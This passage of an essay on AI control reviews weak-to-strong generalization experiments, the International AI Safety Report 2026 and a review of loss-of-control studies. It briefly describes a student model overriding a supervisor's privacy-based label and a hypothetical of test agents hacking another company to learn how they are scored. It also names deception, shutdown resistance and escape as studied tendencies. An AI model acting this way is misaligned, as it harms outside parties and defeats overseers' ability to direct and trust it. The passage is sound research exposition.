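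Burns and colleagues tried this on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. On the language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was only about as good as GPT-2, a model four years older. Recovery rose to nearly 80 per cent with an extra training term, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes as strengthening the large model's confidence in its own predictions. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. This is the most worrying of the three results, because developers use such predictions to train AI assistants to behave well. Burns and colleagues concluded that the usual training on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improved it.

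In Yampolskiy's terms, a student that copied every label would be under explicit control, while one that works out the intended task is closer to aligned control. But the student does better by overruling its supervisor, which is welcome only when she is wrong about a fact. If she marked an answer as bad because it revealed somebody's medical history, a confident student might treat that label as another mistake.

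The experiments were also easier than the real problem would be. Burns and colleagues had the correct answers to measure each student against, whereas people supervising a superhuman system would often have none. They used those answers many times while developing their methods, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for a fairer test. They also warn that GPT-4 was trained on text written by people, which already included human-level work on tasks like these. Superhuman knowledge would not be in that text, and a weak supervisor might find it harder to draw out.

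Later work has found that the size of the gap between supervisor and student matters a great deal. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports an image-recognition experiment with AlexNet, a network from 2012, as the supervisor. When the supervisor was nearly as good as the student could ever be, the student recovered much of the difference, but it recovered a steadily smaller share as the supervisor fell further behind. This fits the pattern among babies, pets and staff, where the weaker party can ask for more when the gap is small.

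*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses mathematically the limits of training a stronger student model with a weaker teacher. The teacher has to be reasonably accurate on new examples, and its confidence has to match its accuracy, so that it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent sure. The student must not train for too long on the teacher's flawed labels, or it will start to learn the flaws. Under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree, so a student that always agrees with its teacher has no guaranteed advantage. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

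These experiments are a more useful precedent than the caterpillar, because the more capable party is an AI system and the less capable one has no special control over its body. They show that a weaker system can direct a stronger one to a task and get better work than it could do itself. But this is open-loop control, because the weaker system supplies its labels beforehand and gets no feedback on how the stronger one uses them. The experiments also didn't give the stronger system a goal of its own to defend.

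### The evidence in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities they would need to escape control, but not at levels that would let them do it. For a severe loss of control, a system would need those abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and enough access to the outside world. According to the report, experts disagree widely about such scenarios. Some think they will never happen, while others consider human extinction plausible.

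Less severe failures could still be serious. For example, a developer might test the hacking skills of several hundred agents, and some of them might break into another company's computers to find out how the test is scored. Like the agent that ran to the coin's old position, they would be pursuing something connected with the score instead of the task people meant to set.

The developer would have lost the ability to direct these agents reliably, which is part of what the EU's definition covers. It would not have lost control in the International Report's sense if its staff could stop them quickly and easily. But the staff might learn of the break-in only when the other company reported it, and being able to stop a system is of limited use while nobody in charge knows what it is doing.

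Experiments so far give only weak evidence about how close AI systems are to a severe loss of control. In October 2026 Uuk and colleagues published a review of 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception or resisting shutdown. They rated the overall evidence "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards the danger but has serious weaknesses. The rating does not estimate how likely the danger is. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. The reviewers doubt that any responsible study of the most dangerous abilities could, because researchers would have to let a system try to escape in the real world.
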